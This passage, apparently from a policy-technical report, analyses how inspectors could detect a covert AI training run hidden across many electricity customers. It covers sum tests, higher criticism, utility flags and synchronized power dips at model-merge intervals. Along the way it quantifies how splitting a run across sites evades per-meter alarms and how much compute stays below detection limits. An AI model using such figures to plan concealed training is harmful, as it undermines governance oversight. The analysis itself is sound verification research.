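At a 20 kW site, the score averages +0.5 when the chips are running and −0.5 when there are none. Individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so they often have the wrong sign. But as scores are added together, the average total grows faster than its standard deviation. Ten readings from covert sites total 5 on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 150, and twenty total 10, a ratio of about 22,000.

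If the load and the spread are the same at every site, only the residual x differs between the sites' scores, so adding the scores is equivalent to adding the residuals. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test for a known group of N identical covert sites uses only the total of their readings.

That total shifts by N·s, because every site contributes its full load. Its spread grows more slowly, because some errors are positive and others negative. For independent errors the variances add (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), so the total has a standard deviation of √N·σ. Dividing the shift by the spread gives

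d′ = N·s/(√N·σ) = √N·s/σ

A hundred covert sites of 20 kW each shift their total by 2,000 kW against a spread of 200 kW, which gives a d′ of 10. A site with one H100 has a d′ of 0.05, but 10,000 such sites together have a d′ of 5. Doubling d′ requires four times as many sites, or four times as many days at the same sites, because a second day counts the same as a second site in the formula.

The formula assumes that the inspector already has a list of the covert sites. This can be nearly true when the inspector suspects a particular group of premises, such as all the warehouses one company rents. If 50 warehouses each held 16 H100s, none would stand out in a day's readings, but their total would have a d′ of 5.7. A search of a whole region starts without such a list.

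### A hidden load among a million customers

Suppose that a total hidden load S lies somewhere among M monitored sites. The inspector doesn't know which sites hold it or how many there are, and so adds up the residuals of all M. Each kilowatt of hidden load raises this sum by one kilowatt, wherever it is. The innocent sites add no shift, but they do add noise. With equal and independent errors,

d′ = S/(σ√M)

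The number of covert sites doesn't appear in the formula. For the example run, S is 10 megawatts. A million customers with a spread of 20 kW each have a total spread of 20 megawatts, so d′ is 0.5 for one day of readings. If the errors on different days are also independent, 90 days of readings increase d′ by a factor of √90, or about 9.5, to 4.7. The next table, an original calculation on these assumptions, compares the sum with a single covert site's own meter.

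| Covert sites | Load per site | d′ at one site, 1 day | d′ at one site, 90 days | d′ of the sum, 1 day | d′ of the sum, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 kW | 500 | 4,700 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 100 kW | 5 | 47 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 20 kW | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 5 kW | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 kW | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

Splitting the run across enough sites defeats alarms on individual meters but doesn't change the sum across sites. To limit false alarms to about one among a million customers, an inspector has to set each meter's alarm threshold at 4.75 standard deviations. At that threshold, one day's readings would flag about 60 sites in the 100-site version and usually none in the 500-site version.

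Over 90 days, the d′ for a single 20 kW site is 9.5, which would be enough to detect every such site from its own meter without pooling. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that daily errors are independent. If a bakery adds a night shift, its readings stay above the prediction for months, and averaging over 90 days doesn't remove an error that lasts 90 days. Even if daily errors were independent, a developer with one chip at each of 10,000 sites would escape detection at each site, while the sum of the readings across all sites would still have a d′ of 4.7.

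The sum is poor at detecting a few large sites. A single 10-megawatt site has a d′ of 500 at its own meter on the first day, but only 0.5 in the sum. Even when the sum crosses the alarm threshold, the inspector learns only that the region is using more electricity than predicted, and has to find out where and why by other means.

Nearly all of the noise comes from innocent customers. The 500 covert sites contribute a spread of only about 450 kW, so an inspector who could add up those meters alone would have a one-day d′ of 22. Ruling out innocent customers therefore makes detection easier. If the inspector can exclude 750,000 of the million customers, perhaps because their grid connections are too small, the spread falls to 10 MW and the one-day d′ doubles to 1. This assumes that all the covert sites remain on the list. If half of the hidden load were among the excluded customers, d′ would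 be back at 0.5. Keeping a fraction f of the customers improves d′ only if they hold more than √f of the hidden load.

### How long the sum takes to detect the run

The developer has done most of the training by the time the sum becomes reliable. The next table shows the growth of d′ alongside the legal thresholds that the example run passes. It is an original calculation that allows the inspector a 1% chance of a false alarm for the whole region.

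| Days since the start | Training total reached | d′ of the sum | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ban threshold | 0.9 | 7% |
| 30 | 10^25 FLOP, the EU figure | 2.7 | 66% |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the end of the run | 4.7 | 99.2% |

The summed readings are almost useless for catching the developer as it crosses the treaty's ban threshold. They have about a two-in-three chance of revealing the run by the time it reaches the EU figure, and would probably reveal it by the end.

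These hit rates assume that the inspector starts adding readings on the day the run starts. An inspector who doesn't know that date will include days with noise and no signal. If the sum covered 180 days and the run occupied only the last 90, d′ would fall from 4.7 to 3.4 and the hit rate would fall to 85%.

### The division that is hardest to detect

In a real region the spread differs from customer to customer, and a few large customers can account for much of the variance in the total. A steel mill with a spread of 5 megawatts has a variance of 25 (in megawatts squared), compared with 400 for the region's million customers combined. Sixteen such mills would double the variance of the total and cut the one-day d′ from 0.5 to 0.35. Giving these large customers less weight, or leaving them out, may help, depending on where the developer has put the load.

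In a simple example, a developer divides 50 kW between two meters with independent errors, one with a spread of 10 kW and the other 20 kW. If the inspector knew the division, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best weights for the two readings. The plain sum of the readings has a spread of √(10² + 20²), or 22.4 kW, so its d′ is 50/22.4, or about 2.2, however the developer divides the load.

| Load at the quieter meter | Load at the noisier meter | d′ of the best test for that division | d′ of the plain sum |
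|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 0 kW | 5.0 | 2.24 |
| 25 kW | 25 kW | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 10 kW | 40 kW | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0 kW | 50 kW | 2.5 | 2.24 |

An inspector who knew how the load was divided would never do worse than the plain sum and would usually do better. Guessing the division is risky. For example, the best test for the top row ignores the noisier meter, so its d′ would be zero if the whole load were at that meter. The plain sum has a d′ of 2.24 in every row, and no test can beat it when the division is 10 kW and 40 kW.

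The same holds for any number of meters, including meters with related errors. The covariance matrix Σ is a table with one row and one column for each site. Its diagonal holds each site's variance, and the other entries measure how strongly the errors at two sites rise and fall together. Let m be the list of hidden loads at the sites, which add up to S, and let e be a list of ones of the same length. For a division m that the inspector knows, the best test has

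d′² = mᵀΣ⁻¹m

The developer's safest choice is the m that makes this as small as possible while still adding up to S. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) sets the limit:

S² = (eᵀm)² ≤ (eᵀΣe)·(mᵀΣ⁻¹m)

The term eᵀΣe is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, which equals the variance of the total. It follows that

d′ ≥ S/(standard deviation of the total)

The two sides are equal when m is proportional to Σe, meaning that each site's share of the load is proportional to the covariance between its own error and the total error. This division is possible only if no share is negative. For this division, the best weights, Σ⁻¹m, are the same for every site, so the plain sum is the best test against the division that is hardest to detect.

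The sum has the same d′ against every other division, so an inspector who uses it can guarantee a d′ of S divided by the standard deviation of the total. No other test can guarantee more. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point, because neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

The plain sum is also practical because the inspector needs only the spread of the total, which can be estimated from past totals. A million customers form half a trillion pairs, too many to estimate a covariance for each one reliably. The spread of the total already includes the effect of errors that rise together, as they do in a heat wave, because such errors make it larger.

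However, the guarantee is pessimistic for AI training. If all customers have the same spread and independent errors, a run is hardest to detect when it is divided equally among them. The example run would then draw 10 watts at each of a million customers, about a hundredth of what one H100 draws. A developer can't divide a chip, so the run occupies at most 10,000 sites and leaves at least 99% of customers untouched. Tests that look for unusual sites use this unevenness, which is lost in the sum.

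### The same result in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem before it came up in AI. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium, accountants compare the amount recorded in the books with the amount they measure. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. It is rarely zero even when nothing is missing, because every measurement has an error. Jaech noted in *On Forming Linear Combinations of Accounting Data to Detect Constant Small Losses* that specialists had known for years that the MUF of a single accounting period can't reveal small losses that build up over time. Similarly, one day's meter readings can't reveal small amounts of covert computing that add up over time.

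Statisticians tried to solve this by combining periods. *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (Avenhaus and Frick, 1974) treated the inspector and the diverter as opponents in a game and looked for its saddle point over several inventory periods. The fullest derivation is in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985), a report from the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe, Germany. It assumes that a diverter spreads a fixed total loss over n periods in a way the inspector doesn't know. The measurement errors in different periods may be related, and a covariance matrix describes how.

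They found that the test with the highest guaranteed detection probability adds up the MUF of all the periods. That is the same as drawing up one balance for the whole time and ignoring every inventory in between. They credit the saddle-point proof to a 1981 article by Avenhaus and Jaech, *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. In the notation used here, their formula for the guaranteed probability is

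hit rate = Φ(S/(standard deviation of the total) − z)

where z is 2.33 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a d′ of 4.74 this gives the 99.2% in the 90-day row above.

The derivation is for periods of time, but the algebra also works if the n balances are for n buildings, or for every combination of a building and a day. For electricity, this means that if an inspector wants a guarantee against every possible way of dividing the covert load, a million separate meters are no better than one meter on the total, except that records of individual customers may allow better predictions. Separate meters are worth their cost when the inspector can rule out some divisions or needs to know where the load is.

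Avenhaus and colleagues also point out that maximizing the probability of detection conflicts with detecting a loss early. The probability is highest if the inspector waits until the end and tests once, but a loss in the first period then goes unnoticed until the last. An earlier review, *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984), found that statisticians could work out the best procedure explicitly when the number of periods was fixed, but had only a general framework and a set of plausible procedures for monitoring with no end date.

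One compromise in the Karlsruhe report is to test the running total after every period, with stricter thresholds to control the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose the inspector in the example run tests the sum on days 30, 60 and 90 and allows each test a third of the 1% false-alarm rate. By an original calculation, the day-30 test then has a hit rate of 51%, the day-60 test 88% and the day-90 test 98%. The day-90 hit rate is about one percentage point lower than with a single test on that day, but the inspector has an even chance of catching the run two months earlier.

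However, Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running several different test procedures at once, because each adds its own false alarms and the overall rate gets out of control. They compared the main procedures on a model plant and found that none was best in all circumstances.

### The square root law

Rearranging the formula for the sum shows how much load can stay hidden at a given d′:

S = d′·σ·√M

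The load a developer can hide grows with the square root of the number of customers. At a d′ of 0.5, a developer can hide 10 megawatts among a million customers, 20 megawatts among four million and 100 megawatts among a hundred million. A larger region can hide more in total but less per customer, with the hidden load falling from 10 watts per customer to 5 and then to 1.

Steganography researchers call the same pattern the square root law. They study how to hide a message inside an ordinary file such as a photograph. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a file with four times as many elements can carry a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection, so each element carries half as much of the message on average.

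Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a version for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden listens and tries to tell the transmission from background noise. The warden's performance is measured by adding the probability of a false alarm when the sender is silent to the probability of a miss when the sender is transmitting. Blind guessing gives a sum of 1. To keep the sum close to 1 over n uses of the channel, the sender can send only on the order of √n bits. If the sender tries to exceed that order, then as n grows, either the warden detects the transmission with near certainty or the receiver can't read it.

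This criterion is much stricter than the ones inspectors usually apply. For two bell curves, the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities is 2(1 − Φ(d′/2)). For the example run, the sum is 0.80 on the first day and 0.02 after 90 days. The sum stays at 0.9 or above for 90 days only if d′ does not exceed 0.25. At that limit, a developer in the assumed region could hide about 0.5 megawatts, or some 530 H100s. This is also an original calculation that assumes independent errors.

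An inspector can add up electricity readings directly because chips can only add to a building's consumption. A radio signal swings above and below zero, so it would cancel out if the warden added up the readings, and the warden has to look for extra signal power instead. Bash and colleagues show that, to stay hidden, the sender must reduce the power of each symbol in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of symbols. In both problems, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of independent readings, so the hider has to reduce the evidence in each one as their number grows.

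Splitting a training run across sites most closely resembles batch steganography, in which the sender spreads one message over many files and the detector pools the evidence from all of them. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes theoretical work suggesting that the sender probably does best by either putting the message in as few files as possible or spreading it as thinly as possible. Which is better depends on the detector, and there were no practical pooled detectors to test the theory against. If the detector simply adds up the site readings, how the developer divides the run makes no difference, because every division has the same d′.

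The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that in some models of steganography the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the cover. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives the example of messages hidden in the timing of items passing through a queue. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the law to a broad class of channels and calculated its exact constants, provided that the sender has no combination of signals that looks exactly like silence to the warden.

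For electricity, the corresponding condition is that a covert load must raise the residuals, which it doesn't do if it predates the inspector's records. The √M in the formula also assumes that errors are independent. When errors affect many customers at once, the spread of the total grows faster than √M, so a larger load can stay hidden.

Where the assumptions hold, the law also limits how much training a developer can hide over time. The energy that can stay hidden at a fixed d′ grows with the square root of the number of days, so a run four times as long can contain only twice as much training. A developer that kept d′ at 3 or below in the assumed region, with chips as efficient as those in the example run, would need about six and a half years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much harder to enforce this way. A run that just reached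 it in 90 days would draw about 3.3 megawatts on average and have a d′ of 1.5, which gives the inspector a 22% chance of detecting it at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

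## Finding a few hundred sites among a million

The plain sum of a region's residuals gives every customer the same weight, but in the 500-site version of the example run, only one customer in 2,000 hosts a covert site. An inspector who suspects that the developer used a few hundred sites can do better by concentrating on high readings. Choosing the cutoff is difficult because a million ordinary customers also produce many high readings by chance.

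The comparison below uses the example run after four days. Averaging four independent daily residuals halves their standard deviation from 20 kW to 10 kW. Each covert site raises its own average by 2σ, where σ is 10 kW. The sum has a d′ of 1.0, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, a test based on the sum detects the run only 9% of the time. These figures and those in the tables are original calculations that assume independent, normally distributed errors.

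### A separate alarm for each site

An inspector could instead test each customer separately, but running a million tests creates a problem that statisticians call multiple testing. With an alarm threshold of 3σ, each innocent customer has only a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, yet the region as a whole produces about 1,350 of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in the region at 1%, the inspector has to divide that 1% among the million meters, which leaves each with a chance of one in a hundred million. This division is known as the Bonferroni correction, and it puts the alarm threshold at about 5.6σ, or 56 kW. (The lower figure of 4.75σ used earlier accepts one false alarm on average.)

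A covert site crosses that line only if random variation adds 36 kW to its own 20 kW, which happens at about one site in 6,500. With 500 covert sites, the inspector can expect 0.08 detections and has a 93% chance of missing all of them.

### Counting moderately high readings

A compromise is to set a lower line, which many innocent customers will cross, and check whether more customers cross it than would if all were innocent. The next table shows the result for several lines.

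| Line | Customers expected above it without a run | Ordinary spread of that number | Extra customers due to the run | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 158,655 | 365 | 341 | 0.9 |
| 2σ | 22,750 | 149 | 239 | 1.6 |
| 3σ | 1,350 | 37 | 79 | 2.1 |
| 4σ | 32 | 5.6 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 5σ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

At 3σ, the run adds about 79 customers to an expected 1,350, an excess of 2.1 standard deviations. With a 1% false-alarm rate for the region, this count detects the run about 43% of the time, compared with 9% for the sum and 8% for separate alarms.

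The best threshold is higher than the covert load itself. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found that for weak signals the most informative threshold is twice the signal's strength. A threshold that high excludes most covert sites, but it excludes an even larger proportion of innocent customers, so covert sites make up a larger share of those that remain. Their result applies to very large samples and would put the threshold at 4σ. With a million customers the best threshold is nearer 3.4σ, although any value between 3σ and 4σ works almost as well.

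How much counting helps depends on how long the inspector has been averaging:

| Days averaged | Load at each covert site | d′ of the sum | Excess above 3σ, in standard deviations | Covert sites expected above 5.6σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2σ | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 3σ | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 4σ | 2.0 | 11.4 | 27 |

On the first day, no method works. By day 16, separate alarms find 27 sites, so the inspector hardly needs to count. Counting is most useful in the days between, when the example run has passed the draft treaty's ban threshold but is still far from the EU figure. If errors last for weeks, averaging removes less noise, so this period lasts longer.

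The sum does better than the count when the run is split further. If the developer puts 5 kW at each of 2,000 sites, the load after four days is 0.5σ per site. The best count has an excess of 0.8 standard deviations, while the sum still has a d′ of 1.0. An inspector who doesn't know how many sites to expect should therefore calculate both and use a stricter threshold for each to limit the overall false-alarm rate.

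### Higher criticism

The best cutoff also depends on facts the inspector lacks. An inspector who knew there were 500 covert sites, each raising its reading by 2σ, could calculate the likelihood ratio of every reading and reach a d′ of roughly 3. But Donoho and Jin warn that a likelihood ratio test based on the wrong number or strength of signals may fail. The statistician Yuri Ingster devised a test that avoids this problem by trying a growing list of possibilities, but Donoho and Jin describe his test as complex and closely tied to one model of the noise.

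Donoho and Jin's alternative is called higher criticism, a term that the statistician John Tukey borrowed from biblical scholarship. Tukey told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed judging the tests together by calculating how many standard deviations the number of significant results was above or below the number expected by chance. The psychologist's score was −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would point to more than chance.

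Tukey used one line, at 5%. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every line and take the highest:

HC = max over α of √n·(F(α) − α)/√(α(1 − α))

Here n is the number of sites, α is the false-alarm rate per site at a given line, and F(α) is the fraction of sites that cross that line. To apply the formula, the inspector converts each residual into a p-value, the probability that an innocent customer would have a residual at least that high. Sorting the p-values from smallest to largest gives F(α) at every line. At the 3σ line, α is 0.00135 and the expression inside the maximum has an expected value of 2.1, the excess already calculated.

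Trying many lines makes a high score more likely to occur by chance, so the alarm threshold has to rise. In simulations with 125,000 tests, reported in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), noise alone produced a score above 3.3 about 5% of the time and above 4.0 about 1% of the time. These thresholds rise very slowly with the number of tests, n. They apply to a modified score that ignores p-values below 1/n, because a single freak reading can otherwise dominate the result. Without this modification, the 1% threshold is about 10.

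This test would usually miss the example run on day four, when the expected excess at the best line is only 2.2. It would catch the run soon after, because the excess reaches about 5.5 by day six. A run with twice as many covert sites would be detectable sooner. Donoho and Jin simulated a million readings, 1,000 of them shifted by 2σ, and the scores with and without these signals were well separated.

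### The detection boundary

The theory behind higher criticism uses a model called a sparse mixture. Most readings come from a bell curve centered on zero, and a small fraction ε come from a curve of the same width shifted by μ standard deviations. To study what happens as n grows, statisticians write

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r·ln n)

so that β measures how rare the signals are and r how strong. Ingster proved that a sharp boundary separates the cases that a test can detect from those that no test can:

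ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1

If r is above ρ*(β), the false-alarm and miss rates of the best test both approach zero as n grows. If r is below it, their sum approaches 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. Donoho and Jin proved in 2004 that higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above this boundary and does not require the values of β or r. For separate alarms, the second formula gives the threshold at every β, so they need a stronger signal when β is below 3/4.

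The lower limit of β = 1/2 corresponds to √n covert sites, or 1,000 in a region of a million. Stoepker, Castro and colleagues (2020) explain in *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* that the sum is the best test when there are more signals than this, but when there are fewer, it becomes powerless as n grows.

For the worked case, β is 0.55 and r is 0.145. The boundary value of r is 0.05 for higher criticism and 0.108 for separate alarms, which correspond to loads of 1.2σ and 1.7σ. The actual load of 2σ is above both, so in theory both methods should succeed. In practice, separate alarms find 0.08 sites on average and higher criticism usually misses the run, because a million customers are too few for the theory to be reliable this close to the boundary.

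Donoho and Jin acknowledged in 2004 that the sample needed near the boundary can become enormous. In one of their examples, 1,000 of a million readings are shifted by about 1.2σ, and the expected excess at the recommended line is 1.6. Keeping β and r the same but increasing the sample to ten billion readings raises the excess only to 2.3. Noise alone tends to produce a maximum of about 2.5.

### When the noise is not a bell curve

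Counting also requires the inspector to know how many innocent customers should exceed 3σ. In the worked example, the covert run adds 79 high readings to the 1,350 expected from innocent customers, an increase of 6%. If 0.15% of innocent customers exceeded 3σ instead of the 0.135% that a bell curve predicts, the region would have 1,500 high readings without any covert site, and the extra 150 would look like about two runs of the example's size.

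Higher criticism doesn't depend on a bell curve, but each p-value must be calculated from the correct distribution of the noise. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), the method reaches the detection boundary in many other settings, including one in which signals vary in strength, as they would if covert sites held different numbers of chips. The paper says it's unclear whether the method can be adapted to give the best test when each site provides several kinds of measurement, such as power and heat.

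Stoepker and colleagues try to learn that distribution from the readings. They shuffle the readings among the streams and days, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times to see what scores occur without any pattern among the streams. The few anomalous streams have little effect on the result because most of the readings are ordinary. In simulations with 1,000 streams, 12 of them anomalous, this method did almost as well as a test that used the true distribution.

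The shuffling assumes that ordinary readings are independent and all come from the same distribution, which may not be true of electricity customers. The inspector would first have to put readings from a small shop and a steel mill on a common scale. Extreme days are also a problem because they can give the noise very heavy tails. For such noise, Stoepker and colleagues conjecture that reaching the boundary requires the number of readings per stream to grow faster than the number of streams, but the inspector has only 90 days of readings for a million customers.

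Stoepker and colleagues also tested the method on real data, the daily COVID-19 diagnoses in 355 Dutch municipalities between March and August 2020. After removing obvious outliers, they looked in each five-day window for a few municipalities with unusually many cases. At the 5% level, the test raised an alarm in 113 of 146 windows when they used the raw case rates, and in 43 when they used the residuals of a simple model that predicted each day's rate from the day before. The researchers had no independent record of local outbreaks, so they could not tell how many alarms were correct. Still, the difference shows that the number of alarms depends strongly on the quality of the prediction.

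### Detecting a run without identifying its sites

An inspector can infer from a high count that some customers probably have covert loads, but not which ones. In the worked case, about 1,430 customers exceed 3σ, but only 79 of them, or one in 18, have covert loads. Stoepker and colleagues say that identifying the anomalous streams requires much stronger signals than detecting that some exist, and that detection is sometimes possible when identification is not.

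The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common way to identify signals, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. With a limit of 10%, it would flag no sites on day four more than half the time. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review describes the procedure as suited to rare but strong signals, and higher criticism as suited to signals that are both rare and weak.

Identifying covert sites more accurately mainly requires averaging the readings for longer. To get a list that contains half of the covert sites and only about five innocent customers, the inspector has to set the threshold at 4.4σ. Averaging then has to reduce the noise until the covert load also equals 4.4σ, which takes about 20 days.

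However, an inspector who can visit premises doesn't need such a clean list. On day four, about 43 customers exceed 4σ, and 11 of them are covert. Visiting all 43 would almost certainly uncover part of the run, and the chips or network records found there could lead to the rest. These visits are more useful than a statistical alarm alone, and they work even when the count is too low to raise one. This result also depends the most on the bell-curve assumption, since lawful customers who really are unusual will collect at the top of the list.

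### Sending a flag instead of a reading

So far we have assumed that the inspector has every reading. A utility may refuse to share them because hourly electricity use can reveal details of a customer's business. It may offer only to flag the customers whose use looks suspicious. Engineers call this decentralized detection. Each sensor sends a short message to a fusion center, which makes the final decision.

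Research on distributed detection began with radar. Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended detection theory to sensors in different places working as a team. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, explain that sending data was expensive at the time, so designers compressed it at each radar. That reason largely no longer applies to electricity data. One number a day from each of a million customers for 90 days is 90 million numbers, which fit easily on a memory card.

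Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how the fusion center should combine yes-or-no results. Each "yes" adds ln(hit rate/false-alarm rate) to a total, and each "no" adds ln((1 − hit rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate)). If every meter has the same two rates, the total depends only on the number of "yes" results, so counting the customers above 3σ is a test of this kind.

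The rule assumes that the verdicts are independent. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends it to correlated verdicts, but the fusion center then needs correlation coefficients for every pair of sensors, every group of three, and so on, which nobody could estimate for a million meters.

A flag also discards information. Suppose the covert load is a small fraction s of one standard deviation, and the utility flags readings above τ standard deviations. The load raises the chance of a flag by about s·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the height of the bell curve at τ. A flag has a standard deviation of √(Q(τ)(1 − Q(τ))), where Q(τ) is the share of ordinary readings above τ. Dividing the first by the second gives the flag's d′, while the full reading has a d′ of s. Information is proportional to the square of d′, so

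share of information kept = φ(τ)²/[Q(τ)(1 − Q(τ))]

| Line for raising a flag | Information kept | Flags needed to match one full reading |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 1.5% | 69 |

A flag set at the median, which shows only whether a customer used more or less than predicted, keeps nearly two-thirds of the information. A flag set at 3σ keeps almost none, because it is the same for nearly every customer whether or not there is a covert load.

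The difference matters most when a run is split very finely. With one chip at each of 10,000 sites, the full readings give a d′ of 4.7 after 90 days. Daily flags at the median reduce d′ to 3.8, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the inspector still detects the run 93% of the time. Daily flags at 3σ reduce d′ to about 0.6, and the detection rate falls to 4% at the same false-alarm rate.

For a run with a few hundred sites, the ranking of the flags reverses, so no single flag suits both kinds of run. In the worked case, counting customers above the median gives an excess of only 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.1 for counting those above 3σ.

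The period that a flag covers is just as important. The excess of 2.1 comes from averaging four days of readings before applying the threshold. If the utility instead flags each day's reading at 3σ and the inspector adds up the four daily counts, the excess is only 0.6. An inspector who receives only the flags can't recover the averages.

Chamberland and Veeravalli are more optimistic about short messages. They say that having more sensors more than makes up for coarser data, though this doesn't help an inspector who already has every meter in the region. They also say that the first few bits usually contain most of the information relevant to detection, which is useful to that inspector. By a calculation made for this report, a message with four well-chosen levels keeps about 88% of the information about a small shift, and one with eight keeps about 97%. Most of those levels are near the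 middle of the curve, so a search for a few hundred sites would need additional ones in the upper tail.

### The data needed for pooling

A monitoring system that records only sites above a high alarm threshold can't pool its data later, because it has discarded most of the evidence. To pool readings, an inspector needs a residual for every customer in the region, including those that look ordinary, and a way to follow each customer from day to day. The inspector also needs to know how much each customer's residual usually varies, and needs records from a period when a training run was unlikely, to learn how many customers normally exceed each threshold.

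If utilities won't release individual readings, they could calculate the residuals themselves and average them over periods of several lengths, such as one, four, nine and 30 days. For each period they would report the total residual and the number of customers above each of perhaps ten thresholds, from the median to 5σ. These figures don't identify any customer, but they are enough to calculate the sum and a close approximation to higher criticism. Stoepker and colleagues show that checking a limited set of thresholds still reaches the detection boundary. The utilities would have to keep the underlying readings so that, when a count is too high, the inspector can ask for the addresses with the highest residuals.

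## Timing patterns shared by sites in the same run

Sites in the same training run have to exchange updates. If they all stop computing at the same moments to do so, their power draw falls and rises together, and an inspector who compares meters might notice. A list of the addresses with the highest residuals doesn't show which of them belong together. A bakery with a new night shift and a back room with 20 chips can have the same residual for months, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nothing in a small site's own power draw sets it apart from outside.

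### Power swings in large clusters

Engineers have measured power swings in large clusters because the swings can damage the power grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, gives power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. In each training step, every chip processes its share of the data at close to its maximum rated power, then waits at close to idle power while the chips combine their results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when this communication starts.

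The chips work in sync, so their drops in power coincide and can add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the readings that Choukse and colleagues published, most of the swings' energy lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. They warn that the power draw of several data centers on one grid can swing together if the centers work on the same job.

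That warning applies to data centers with links fast enough to combine results after every step. In a split run over ordinary internet connections, each site goes through its steps at its own pace, so the second-by-second swings at different sites don't line up. The sites share only the much slower rhythm of merging their copies of the model.

### How often the sites merge

The best-known method for split runs is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. After a set number of steps, all the sites average their changes and start the next round from the same merged model. *DiLoCo* (2023), which introduced the method, tested intervals of 50 to 2,000 steps and settled on 500. In the original version, computing and communication alternate, so the chips are idle during each exchange.

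Two teams that trained models over the internet have published their timings. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 112 H100s on three continents. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight chips. It also gives timings from an earlier test of the team's method, SparseLoCo, on a smaller model.

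| Run | Computing per round | Exchange per round | Share of time spent exchanging | Swing at a site with 20 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, sites in the US | 38 min | 103 s | 4% | 2.0 kW |
| INTELLECT-1, US and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 14% | 3.8 kW |
| INTELLECT-1, worldwide | 38 min | 469 s | 17% | 4.1 kW |
| SparseLoCo test, 8 billion parameters | 4.5 min | 12 s | 4% | 0.9 kW |
| Covenant-72B | 20 min | 70 s | 6% | 2.1 kW |

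The last column is an original calculation that applies these timings to a site in the example run. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so if 20 of them draw 80% less power during an exchange, the site's load drops by 11.2 kW. The swing is the standard deviation that these drops cause in one-minute average readings. The swing is much smaller than the drop because the chips are computing most of the time.

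INTELLECT-1 also had much longer pauses. New machines joined every few days, and the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while a new machine downloaded the model. If all 500 sites in the example run stopped like this, the region's load would fall by 5.6 megawatts for at least half an hour. Nobody has published timings for a run with hundreds of sites, where exchanges could take longer and the slowest site could delay many others.

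### Comparing every pair of sites

Sites in the same run pause at the same time when they merge, so an inspector could look for power dips that coincide across sites. Repeated dips at a single meter are weaker evidence because refrigeration compressors also switch on and off several times an hour, but compressors in different buildings switch independently. Comparing sites also works when the interval between merges is irregular. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), for example, the number of steps varies from round to round, but each merge still involves all the sites.

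The inspector first has to remove slow errors, such as those caused by the bakery's night shift, by comparing each minute's reading with those in the hour or so around it. This leaves short-term noise, and we assume its standard deviation, σ, is 5 kW for one-minute readings. This is lower than the 20 kW used for daily readings because most of the error in that figure lasts for hours or days, so the comparison removes it.

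Suppose k of M customers are covert sites whose swings have the same size a and the same timing. For each minute, the inspector multiplies the short-term residuals of two sites, then adds up the products. If the sites are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If both are covert, their residuals tend to rise and fall together, so the products average a².

There are about M²/2 pairs of customers, of which about k²/2 consist of two covert sites. Over T minutes, the run therefore shifts the sum of all the products by

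shift = (k²/2)·T·a²

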